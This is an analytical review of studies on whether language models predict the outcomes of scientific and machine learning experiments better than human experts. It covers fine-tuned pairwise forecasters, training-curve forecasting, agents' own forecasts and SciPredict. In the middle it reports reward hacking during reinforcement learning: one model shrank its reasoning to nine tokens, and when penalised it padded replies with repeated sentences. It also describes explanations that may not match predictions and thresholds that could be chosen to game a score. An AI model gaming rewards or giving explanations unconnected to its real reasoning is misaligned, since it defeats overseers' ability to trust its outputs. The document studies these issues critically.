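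They then used a language model to look for shortcuts that they hadn't thought of. The model received five pairs at a time, sorted into ideas that the system preferred and ideas that it rejected, and proposed a difference between the two groups. After 500 rounds, the team kept the 289 proposed features that were more prominent in the winning idea for 25% to 75% of the pairs. Averaged across these features, the system's accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the feature was more prominent in the winning idea and 68.5% on the other pairs.

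They flagged a feature as a possible problem if accuracy fell below 62% on pairs where the feature did not point to the winner, which happened for 34 of the 289 features. One flagged feature was whether an idea was tailored to a specific domain. Accuracy was 80.6% when this feature pointed to the winner and 62.0% when it did not. For advanced mathematics, the gap was much smaller, at 79.7% against 73.8%. The experts did worse on this feature, often choosing the more mathematical idea in a subset of pairs where it had lost. This may be a real human weakness, but even a forecaster with a sensible preference for mathematical ideas would do badly on pairs selected because the more mathematical idea lost.

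These tests rule out a system that follows any single feature on the list, because its accuracy would be near 100% on one group of pairs and near zero on the other. They can't rule out a mixture of many weak preferences, each worth a few points, and Wen and colleagues accept that the system may rely on such features. Such a mixture could still be useful for choosing experiments. If tailored methods do win more often, a forecaster should take that into account.

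The same fine-tuning did little for GPT-3.5, an older model whose training data ended in September 2021. Its score rose from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues argue that an easy shortcut in the data would have helped this model too. That is a fair argument against shortcuts in the wording, such as length or tone, but a weaker one against shortcuts that depend on recognising methods from 2022 to 2024, which GPT-3.5 had never seen. The split by date is better evidence against shortcuts of that second kind.

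### Ideas that nobody had published

A forecaster is most useful for ideas that nobody has tried. Wen and colleagues had 35 such ideas from an earlier project by Si, Yang and Hashimoto on AI-generated research ideas. All were new ways of prompting language models. A language model had produced about half of them, and researchers in language processing had produced the rest. Other researchers then built and tested the ideas, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each. None of the ideas or results had appeared online. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline, the existing method it was meant to improve on, and had 33 pairs after dropping ties.

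The system was right on 21 of the 33 new ideas, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%. New ideas often fail, so a rule that always picks the baseline might also do well, but Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the new ideas beat the baseline. If 21 of them lost, the rule would have matched the system's accuracy.

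This is the cleanest of their tests, because it excludes leakage and avoids the bias of published papers towards methods that worked. It is also the closest to what a laboratory would want from such a system. Wen and colleagues suggest using the system to rank ideas inside an automated research pipeline, or as a reward signal when training a model to propose ideas. The second use would be more demanding, because a model rewarded for ideas that the system rates highly could learn to produce the features that raise its ratings, whether or not the ideas work.

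### The follow-up with small models

Mule and colleagues asked whether much smaller models could learn the same task. Their results bear on whether models can learn to compare ideas, but not on how models compare with experts, because they did not test human forecasters.

They took their pairs from PapersWithCode, a now-closed website that ranked published results on public leaderboards. Each question concerns a single benchmark, whereas Wen and colleagues took a vote across several. The better idea can differ between benchmarks. For example, an audio model called EAT ranked first on one sound-classification benchmark and much lower on another, and the fine-tuned models predicted both results correctly. The dataset has 11,488 pairs, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing, nearly all from language processing. Fine-tuned to predict the winner, Qwen3-8B scored 77.1%, against 61.1% for GPT-5,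 a general-purpose model from 2025 without this training. Showing GPT-5 three worked examples made no real difference.

This test is easier than the one Wen and colleagues built, partly because its pairs combine entries from different papers, so the winner may have had a larger model or more training data rather than a better idea. The test also leaves out pairs with close scores. Mule and colleagues measured the gap between two ideas in standard deviations of the leaderboard's scores and kept only pairs about one, two or three apart. The fine-tuned model was right on 70.9% of the pairs in the closest group and about 85% in the other two.

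The main test is also not strictly a forecast, because Mule and colleagues drew the training and test ideas from the same years, though they kept the two sets apart. The makers of Qwen3 haven't published its training cutoff, so the model may have seen some of the results. Mule and colleagues reply that memorisation would have helped the untuned model too, and it scored only 20%. But it scored that low mostly because it changed its answers when the ideas swapped order, so the score doesn't show that it knew nothing about the results.

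Novelty is a stronger clue here than in the earlier study. In the test set, the newer idea won in 55% of pairs and the older one in 21%, and in the rest both ideas came from the same year. Always picking the newer idea, and guessing at random when the years matched, would give the correct answer about 67% of the time, the same as GPT-5's ordinary accuracy. The fine-tuned model reached 80%, so it had learned more than to pick the newer idea, but it did rely on novelty. Under the two-order rule, it scored 84.9% when the newer idea had won and 69.7% when the older one had.

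Mule and colleagues defend this as a real pattern, since methods do improve over time. They are right about past results, but the pattern can't help a laboratory choose between two ideas it had this month. The pairs from the same year are a better guide to that choice, and the model scored 65.4% on them.

Performance fell on newer results from other fields. Mule and colleagues collected 705 pairs from leaderboards outside language processing, in areas such as speech synthesis and molecular properties, using papers from 2024 or later. Under the two-order rule, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 45.7%, the best of its variants 49.1%, and GPT-5 46.0%, which is roughly 55 to 60% in ordinary accuracy. On the 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025, the best variant got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25. Mule and colleagues take this as evidence that training rather than memory explains the gains, but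 a gap of five pairs could easily be chance.

The models did better on the earlier study's test set, which Wen and colleagues shared in a version with 1,750 pairs. The best variant scored 67.5%. That is above the 51.4% of untuned GPT-4.1, the comparison Mule and colleagues make, but below the 77% that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached on almost the same task. The fine-tuned model had retrieval and was trained on pairs of the same kind, but it is still the fairer comparison. Even so, 67.5% from a small model without a search tool is the best evidence that the skill carries over from one collection of ideas to another.

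Mule and colleagues also tried to train their models to give reasons. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it outputs to copy. The reward depended on answering correctly and following a format that included a section for reasoning. One variant learned to leave the reasoning out. Its replies shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and name a winner, and its rewards recovered to their earlier level. When the team penalised short replies, the model padded its replies by repeating three or four sentences.

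Training first on 170 explanations taken from published papers gave better results. One variant produced coherent arguments and scored 71.4%, about six points below the model that gave no reasons. Another reached the same score, but its arguments deteriorated as training went on. For example, it might justify a choice by calling one idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates.

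The abstract of an earlier version, *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas*, presents models of this kind as "transparent filters" that could help people oversee automated research. The experiments don't yet justify calling them transparent. Two variants with the same accuracy gave very different explanations, and the reward didn't depend on whether the reasoning was sound. A fluent explanation may therefore have had little to do with the model's prediction, and a supervisor couldn't tell from the text alone.

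## How well models of 2026 predict machine learning experiments

The 2025 test by Wen and colleagues left it unclear whether language models without special training did better than guessing. General-purpose models from 2026 clearly do better than guessing when they predict machine learning experiments. In five studies from October and November 2026, such models forecast the effects of changes to machine learning programs, how training runs would continue, and the results of experiments they had proposed themselves. None of the five studies collected forecasts from human experts, but one compared models with experts at choosing which experiments to run. The best model reached the same results as the experts with less than half the computing time.

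### Predicting how much a change will help

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked language models to predict an experiment's numerical score, rather than just which of two ideas would do better. They started from working programs for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The tasks included flagging toxic comments, identifying dog breeds in photographs and predicting taxi fares in New York. A language model proposed a change to the program, implemented it and ran it within 15 minutes. Five models then predicted the new score, given the task, the current code and its score, the proposed change and the exact edits to the code.

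For each task, three of the models each proposed four changes to the starting program and two further changes to each of the four resulting programs. This produced 288 ideas, of which 269 remained after the team dropped failed runs and unusable predictions. The team asked for half of the ideas to improve the score and the other half to worsen it while still looking like something a competent researcher might try. To compare results across tasks as different as taxi fares and toxic comments, the team divided every change in score by the standard deviation of the actual changes on the same task.

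Their main measure is R². They plotted each predicted change against the actual change and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the line accounts for, and it equals the square of the correlation r. It is 1 if all the points lie on a sloping line and 0 if predictions and outcomes have no linear relation. Halving every prediction would halve the slope of the line but leave R² unchanged. R² therefore measures how well a forecaster separates better ideas from worse ones, while the slope reflects the size of the predicted changes.

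The correlations in the table are the square roots of the reported R² values, and the fifth column is R² divided by the slope.

| Model | R² | Correlation | Predicted change per unit of actual change (slope) | Actual change per unit of predicted change | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
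| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

A short calculation puts these results on the same scale as the earlier tests with pairs of ideas. If predictions and outcomes together follow a normal distribution, a forecaster with correlation r picks the better of two random ideas with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

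This gives about 75% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62% for Kimi K3, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the improvement since 2025 may be due to an easier question, because Wen and colleagues gave their forecasters short summaries of two methods, while these models could read the whole program. When Bansal and colleagues withheld the code edits, R² fell for the three strongest models, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

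Guessing is also too low a baseline for judging predictions of direction. Judging by how often each proposer's ideas worked, about 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting a decline would be right up to 57% of the time. A forecaster who could tell only whether the proposer was trying to help or to harm would be right about 74% of the time. The proposers were told not to reveal this, but a model may recognise an idea that another model designed to fail. GPT-6 Astra was right 76% of the time, barely above 74%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time, which suggests that it could also tell when a proposer was mistaken.

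Claude Opus 5.5 still made large errors. For example, when GPT-6 Astra was asked to harm the dog-breed program, it proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times as strong in the classifier used to start the training. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

### What a forecast of this quality is worth

Research agents, AI systems that propose and run experiments in a loop, can produce ideas much faster than they can test them. A forecast is useful to these agents if the ideas it ranks highest turn out well. Bansal and colleagues state that, under a simple Gaussian model, the top-ranked idea yields on average a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea.

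Let f be the forecast for an idea and g its actual gain, each measured in standard deviations from its own average. If the two are jointly normal with correlation r, the expected gain of an idea with forecast f is

E[g | f] = r · f.

The highest of n forecasts averages some value m, which is about 1.54 when n is 10. An agent that runs the idea with the highest forecast can expect a gain of r · m, where r = √R². Someone who knew every result in advance could expect a gain of m, so the agent's expected gain is a fraction r of the maximum, whatever the number of ideas. This fraction is √0.49 = 0.7 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.55 for Kimi K3. With ten ideas, Claude Opus 5.5's expected gain is 1.08 out of a possible 1.54.

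Both gains are relative to the average idea, not the existing program. If the average idea lowers the score by half a standard deviation, the best of ten ideas improves on the existing program by 1.04 standard deviations on average, and the one that Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest improves on it by 0.58. The model's top choice then achieves 56% of the possible improvement over the existing program, compared with 70% when both gains are measured from the average idea.

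The 70% figure may also be too high for ordinary research. Half the ideas in this study came from a request to make things worse, which widened the spread of outcomes. An agent normally proposes only changes meant to help, and these are probably harder to tell apart.

The outcomes were also not normally distributed. Most changes had little effect, but a few had a very large effect and weigh heavily in R². One competition asked which online requests for a free pizza had succeeded. Adding a column that recorded whether the giver's name was known improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations, and this one result accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance on that task. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96, and Kimi K3 predicted a decline of 0.54. The column probably gives away much of the answer, since a request that failed has no giver. Noticing this is a useful skill, but a different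 one from predicting how a new training method will behave. The competitions are also public, so although these particular runs can't have been in the models' training data, accounts of what worked for other people may well have been.

Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate large effects, because every slope is below 1. When a change raised the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. The description is accurate, but it doesn't mean that the forecasts were too cautious, because a forecaster who can foresee only part of what happens should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes. If every forecast matched the average result of the ideas that received it, the slope would equal R², which was 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5. Its slope was 0.61, so its forecasts were too large. When it predicted an improvement of one standard deviation,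 the average improvement was only about 0.8, so a laboratory using its forecasts would need to reduce them by about a fifth to correct for this.

The strongest models predicted better when they reasoned more before answering. The R² of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, while the two weakest models hardly changed. The team ran each idea only once, so it couldn't separate prediction errors from random variation between runs, and it is unknown how much further the predictions could improve. All eight tasks were small, and none involved training a language model.

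No human forecasters took part. Four of the five authors work at Autolab AI, and it isn't clear whether the company sells research automation. In any case, the paper makes the modest practical claim that the forecasts can help decide which ideas to test first but can't replace testing them.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Researchers also forecast after an experiment has begun, when they use early results to decide whether to continue. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts on 682 real training runs of language models. A forecaster saw the first 20% of a run, its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicted the rest of the curve at eight points. This is easier than outcome prediction in the strict sense, because some of the result is already visible.

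The comparison was with programs that extend a curve without knowing anything about the experiment. Zhao and colleagues scored each forecaster by how far its error fell below that of simply repeating the last observed value:

skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value).

They averaged the error ratios geometrically across runs. A skill of 0.66 means the typical error was about a third of the error from repeating the last value, and a negative skill means the typical error was larger than that baseline error.

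| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting program |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (first training on a large body of text) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that individual users had uploaded | 0.31 | 0.07 |

In pretraining and fine-tuning, forecasters predict the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve, so a good curve-fitting method can forecast it with little information about the experiment. The language models' lead is much larger on the rewards in reinforcement learning, which jump around from step to step. About a third of Claude Opus 5's lead on rewards came from reading the description and code, which raised its skill from 0.33 to 0.43. On loss curves, the same information sometimes made forecasts worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models on fine-tuning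 runs but scored −0.15 on reinforcement learning.

To test whether models could predict an effect that the curve didn't yet show, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models. In half of the runs, a change to the code froze the model's embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, but only after the observed part of the run had ended. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each identified the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead at the time was right in 46%. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted the size of the damage well, at 0.098 against a measured 0.116. But all 36 pairs tested the same change with different learning rates, schedules and random seeds, so the result is closer to one correct forecast than to 36. On 33 pairs whose runs differed in the length of the final phase of training, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time.

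Neither the language models nor the other methods could reliably predict which runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 runs that eventually failed with 200 similar healthy ones. At a point 2% of the training budget before the failure, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At 10% before the failure, the language models did so 61 to 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then used the forecasters as live alarms and allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best general method, a conventional statistical one that used the shape of the curve, caught 41% of the failures, and language models caught 36%. A simple threshold did better, but it used the same quantity that had defined 38 of the 100 failures. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the recorded curve contains little warning and that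 a forecaster would need to inspect the data, the model's outputs or its internal state.

The forecasts could still save computing time where they were accurate. In a replay of ten sets of pretraining runs, the team continued only the run in each set that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish best. On average, the gap between the chosen run's result and the best one was at most 1% of the range of results in the set. Continuing the runs that were leading at the time would have required about 50% more training to match this in one group of sets and 75% more in the other. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs, using the forecasts was no better than continuing the leaders.

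Zhao and colleagues motivate the test by describing how researchers monitor their training runs, but they report no human forecasts. We therefore don't know whether a person who has supervised hundreds of runs would do better or worse than 0.43 on reward curves.

### What records of past experiments add

Models can also use past results without fine-tuning by reading them before they answer. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* measures the effect with 2,653 experiments that took more than 171,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The experiments cover nine settings, from pretraining small language models to making a finished model run faster.

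Claude Opus 5 first ranked untested changes in five of these settings without seeing any records. Its ranking had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual one. When the model saw records from the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77. Under the same normal approximation as before, it would pick the better of two changes about 68% of the time without records and 79% with them.

The records help simpler methods too. Ridge regression, a standard statistical technique, reached an average of 0.60 with the same records, better than Claude Opus 5 without them. The language model's advantage is clearest when the records come from other settings. In a test on five pretraining settings, Claude Opus 5 had a correlation of 0.63 with no records and 0.73 with records from the other four. From those records, ridge regression reached 0.25, and a method that copies the results of the most similar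 past changes reached 0.36.

The copying method failed, for example, on a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the part of a training program that adjusts the weights). It predicted that the variant would improve the result by 0.018, because changes involving Muon had helped in most of the other settings. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant made the result worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, without any records, predicted that the result would be worse by 0.035.

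The researchers compared 13 language models in one pretraining setting. The best model without records had a correlation of 0.62, and the worst model with records had 0.64. More reasoning helped much less than records did. Raising Claude Opus 5 from the lowest to the highest effort increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. In simulated research with a budget of 24 experiments, records from the same setting increased the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other settings increased it by 11.6%. These figures come from a single setting, so they may not hold elsewhere.

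Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect on training curves. GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39% when it could read the complete curves of three related runs. A numerical program given the same three curves did about as well, with a skill of 0.82 against the model's 0.80. Training on past results still helps. In *MLE-World* (2026), a model trained to predict the output of machine learning programs was right for 77.9% of new programs, against 41.1% for the best model in the comparison without this training.

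These results matter for comparing models with supervisors, because a supervisor remembers what the laboratory has already tried. A model without the laboratory's records is at a disadvantage that has little to do with its ability, so a fair test would give both the same history. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* contains no such test, since no human subjects took part. Ten of its 13 authors list Amazon, which sells computing and AI services, as an employer.

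### Agents' forecasts of their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well models predict the results of experiments they propose themselves. It gave six models seven papers on language processing that had appeared in August and September 2026. Each model worked both alone and as a team of copies. After reading a paper and its code, the model or team proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result and stated the probability that the result would pass it. Other AI agents built and ran the experiments, including those that the proposer had ranked last. All but three of the 415 proposals produced a result. Because the papers were so recent, few of the answers can have been in the models' training data.

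Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Using the pass rate from the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment gave 0.240. The agents scored 0.192, a fifth lower.

The agents did not measurably outperform fresh copies of the same models, which saw only the paper and the five proposals. The agents' score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Designing an experiment may still give an advantage, since the interval includes one nearly half as large as the agents' whole gain over the base rate. Kanke also points out that every proposal had to be complete enough for another agent to build, so the proposals may have contained most of what the proposer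 knew. Averaging the probabilities of all six models gave a score of 0.179, a little better than the agents' forecasts.

An agent can also influence its score by where it sets the threshold. Four agents tested almost the same claim about one of the papers, and three AI reviewers read all four results as supporting the claim. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of five percentage points, and their results passed, but the fourth had set it at eight points and its result failed. An agent that always chose very easy or very hard thresholds could earn an excellent Brier score without knowing much about the research.

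The forecasts did little to help the agents choose experiments. Each agent ranked its five proposals, and in 38% of cases its first choice was the one that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Picking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well as using its ranking. Kanke, the sole author, who is at the University of Minnesota, lists the lack of a human baseline as a limitation. Language models made all the quality judgments, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested.

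### Experts and models choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited people for *TasteVal*, which measures how well a researcher designs a series of experiments and learns from the results. They call this skill experimental taste. Good forecasts should help, but someone can also succeed by trying many things and responding well to what happens, so the main result doesn't measure outcome prediction.

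The benchmark has eight unpublished tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile inputs. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one graphics processor and last up to 120 hours in all. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each first did 4 to 16 hours of paid background reading, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

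Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time a model and the baseline needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models: the baseline needed 2.30 times as much computing time as it did (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that ratio, the model would take about 17 hours to reach the score of an expert who used the full 40. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, while an attempt by an expert cost $9,123, about 32 times as much, mostly in salary at $119 an hour.

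The lead is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the ratios differed greatly between tasks. The 2.30 is also partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and multiplied the result by that model's ratio to the experts. Picking the best of 20 models probably inflates the figure a little, while using the best human attempt on each task lowers it. For Claude Fable 5.1, the interval on the seven tasks it did not refuse was 0.76 to 3.81, so it is unclear whether it beat the experts.

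The tasks also suited the models because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5 on four tasks, its ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version. The experts were better at telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human attempts, they first measured how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

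A separate part of the study did test forecasting. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from these attempts, some proposed by models and some by experts. For each prediction, they saw the earlier experiments in the same attempt and their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608, and random variation alone would leave an error of at least 0.211. The newest models' errors were about halfway between these two figures. No people made predictions. Both authors are at P-Zero Research, and it isn't clear whether it sells research automation.

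Models of 2026 can therefore forecast machine learning experiments well above chance, and at least one can probably choose small, easily scored experiments more efficiently than experts can. Whether models forecast the results better than experts is still as uncertain as it was after the 2025 comparison with 25 experts. Models have improved a good deal since then, so they are more likely to outpredict experts on work the experts don't know, but none of these five studies tested supervisors on their own projects. A small addition to Jaffe and Sherburn's design would bring it close to such a test. Each expert could write down the expected score before sending an experiment to be run, and the models could then forecast the same experiments from the same records.

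## The case that the models' lead is uneven and their confidence unreliable

In physics, chemistry and biology, language models have shown no clear lead over experts. On *SciPredict*, which covers all three fields, 15 models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and experts answered about 20%. The models' confidence ratings were a poor guide to which of their answers were right, whereas the experts could pick out a small group of results that they predicted well. The newest of these models dates from December 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In the social sciences, by contrast, a model from 2023 already did as well as a large group of researchers.

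### Questions, scoring and experts

Sehwag and colleagues had specialists turn recent papers into questions that described each experiment and its measurements but left out the result. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. The specialists skipped simulations and purely theoretical work, and other specialists reviewed every question in two further rounds. The 405 questions cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time. Half are in biology, with a quarter each in physics and chemistry.

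One multiple-choice question about two species of capuchin monkey asks which of four combinations of social tolerance and problem-solving the researchers found. A free-answer question asks how the temperature and flow of a beam of cold atoms change when researchers raise the power of the trap. (The flow increases and the temperature hardly changes.) A numerical question asks how many decibels the output of a light modulator drifts in 16 minutes.

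The scoring is strict. For the modulator, the accepted range runs from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels, so a forecast more than 10% from the middle counts as wrong. A free answer has to meet every criterion on its list, and a question about fear in mice has seven. A forecaster with an 80% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would get that question right only 21% of the time. The experts' free answers earned 36% of the available marks on average, but only 22% were completely right. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the models under test, graded the free answers, though Sehwag and colleagues found no significant difference when GPT-5.2 graded them instead.

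The published percentages are consistent with 39 experts and one answer per question, so the human baseline is one person's answer rather than a panel's. About three quarters of the experts had doctorates. Sehwag and colleagues report matching experts to the test's 33 subfields, but the match was loose in places. The specialties listed for quantum and atomic physics include zoology, and those for organic chemistry include zoology and digital technologies in education.

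The models had no web search, but the experts may have consulted earlier papers. At least one probably did, because an expert's answer that Sehwag and colleagues print in full cites specific figures from such papers.

### What the scores are worth after guessing

The table gives the scores that the experts and four of the 15 models got without any background information. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score of the 15 and Llama 3.1 8B the lowest.

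| Forecaster | Multiple choice (162 questions) | Number (112) | Free answer (131) | All 405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% | 20.6% |
| Experts | 26.5% | 8.9% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 14.7% |

Multiple-choice questions make up 40% of the set and have three or four options. With four options and one right answer, a forecaster who guesses on these and gets everything else wrong scores

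0.40 × 25% = 10%

overall. If every question had only three options, the figure would be 13%. It would be lower than 10% if many questions had several right options. Lucky guesses on the numerical questions would add a little.

Guessing alone would therefore produce about half of the experts' 20%. On the multiple-choice questions, the experts got 43 of 162 right, and a random guesser would get about 40. Seven of the 15 models scored below 25% on these questions. The wrong options may have misled forecasters, because reviewers required those options to follow from reasonable but mistaken assumptions.

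Allowing for guessing also widens the relative gaps between the forecasters. Gemini 3 Pro is about 15 points above the 10% floor, the experts are about 10 points above it, and Llama 3.1 8B is less than 5 points above it. But the five-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the experts could be due to chance. If the two sets of answers were independent, the p-value would be about 0.09, without correcting for choosing the best of 15 models. The error margins on Sehwag and colleagues' leaderboard are narrower because they cover only variation between three runs on the same questions.

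Gemini 3 Pro beat the experts by about 20 questions. About 16 of those were multiple-choice and four were numerical, while free-answer questions added almost nothing to the lead. About 18 of the 20 were in chemistry, where the experts got 9 of 102 questions right. That is no better than guessing if the three question forms are equally common in each field. Gemini 3 Pro got 26% of the chemistry questions right, so they could be answered, and the experts may just be a weak baseline in that field. In physics and biology together, the experts scored 24% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 25%.

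Extra information helped the models more than the experts. When questions included background facts that specialists had selected, the models' accuracy rose by about three points on average, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both reached 27.3%. The experts' correct answers rose from 82 to 85. The best models then led by about six points, which is slightly more convincing. But most models did worse when they had to write their own background facts first. The score of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 19.8% to 15.0%. Sehwag and colleagues also found that including facts in the question helped even when a model could already state those facts if asked. Part of the difficulty seems to be picking out which facts matter for a particular experiment.

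### Experts' ratings of predictability

Sehwag and colleagues also had each forecaster rate three things from 1 to 5 for every question: their confidence in the answer, the difficulty of the question, and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. The experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated impossible to predict and about 80% of those they rated very predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

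The 80% applies to only a small part of the test. Let n be the number of questions in the experts' top group. They got 82 questions right in all, and if they were right on at least 5% of the questions outside the top group, then

0.80n + 0.05(405 − n) ≤ 82,

so n can't be much above 80, or a fifth of the questions. It is probably well below that, because the middle groups should have done better than 5%. The number matters for how far to trust the result. If the experts were right on 32 of 40 questions, their true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. With 8 of 10, it could be as low as 49%.

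The experts' average feasibility rating was 2.85. If their accuracy had risen in equal steps from 5% at the lowest rating to 80% at the highest, they would have scored about 40% overall, twice their actual score. Most of the rise must therefore come near the top of the scale. The experts could recognise a few results they were able to predict, but their ratings were much less informative about their accuracy on the other questions.

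Some of those top ratings may reflect results that were already nearly known. One question was to predict a measurement from the second phase of a particle physics experiment. The expert found that the first phase had given about 0.4, answered 0.4, and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. This is a legitimate way to forecast, but it depends more on knowing the earlier measurement than on working out what the experiment will do.

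The form of the question also explains part of the pattern. The experts rated the numerical questions less feasible to predict, at 2.4 on average against about 3.0 for the other two forms, and got far fewer of them right. Anyone who knows that exact values are hard to predict could produce some of this calibration without knowing any chemistry. But form alone can't explain the 80% accuracy in the top group, because the experts' accuracy on every form was below 27%. They must also have distinguished between questions of the same form.

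The models' confidence ratings were mostly high. Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, averaged 4.7 out of 5 and was right 17% of the time. The experts averaged 3.0. When the background facts raised the models' accuracy, their confidence hardly changed.

Still, the claim that accuracy stays near 20% regardless of confidence is too broad for the stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was 2.2 on numerical questions, where its accuracy was 14%, and 3.8 on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy was 34%. The scientific fields also fell in the same order by average confidence as by accuracy, with chemistry lowest and physics highest. On free-answer questions, however, its average confidence was 3.7, almost as high as on multiple choice, although it got only 18% right. Its ratings give some indication of which broad types of question it answers more accurately, but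 a researcher needs to know which individual forecasts to trust.

The experts' ratings also predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did. Models did better on questions that experts had rated feasible than on those they had rated difficult. An expert's rating therefore measures something about the question as well as the expert's knowledge, which could help in choosing questions to test a supervisor. Question form probably explains part of this pattern, since models and experts both did worst on numerical questions. Sehwag and colleagues could check how much it explains by comparing high- and low-rated questions within each form.

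### Why two tests disagree about the models' confidence

On BrainBench, the models were right more often when they were more confident. Much of the disagreement with *SciPredict* probably comes from how each study measured confidence. BrainBench uses the gap in perplexity, whereas on *SciPredict* the model rates its own confidence from 1 to 5. Learning to predict text does not by itself make that rating match the model's probabilities, and training the model to be a helpful chatbot may favour confident replies. A five-point scale also does little to separate good forecasts from bad ones when nearly every answer gets a 4 or a 5.

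Sehwag and colleagues considered using the models' probabilities but decided against it. A model assigns probabilities to single tokens, and the same claim can be worded in many ways, so a low probability for one sentence needn't mean low confidence in the result. BrainBench largely avoids this problem because the two versions of each abstract share almost all their wording.

The studies also used different models and different kinds of questions. BrainBench questions offer two choices and cover one field, while most *SciPredict* questions have no options. Researchers could make a direct comparison with little effort by calculating the perplexity of each multiple-choice option in *SciPredict* with a model whose weights are public, such as Llama 3.1 8B. They could then see whether the gaps in perplexity between options predict the model's accuracy better than the ratings it writes.

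Models' stated confidence may also have improved since. In Kanke's 2026 study, AI agents gave probabilities for the results of experiments they had proposed, and their forecasts scored a fifth better than the base rate. This shows that a model's stated confidence can be useful, but the experiments were in machine learning and had yes-or-no results, so the finding may not carry over to a chemistry laboratory.

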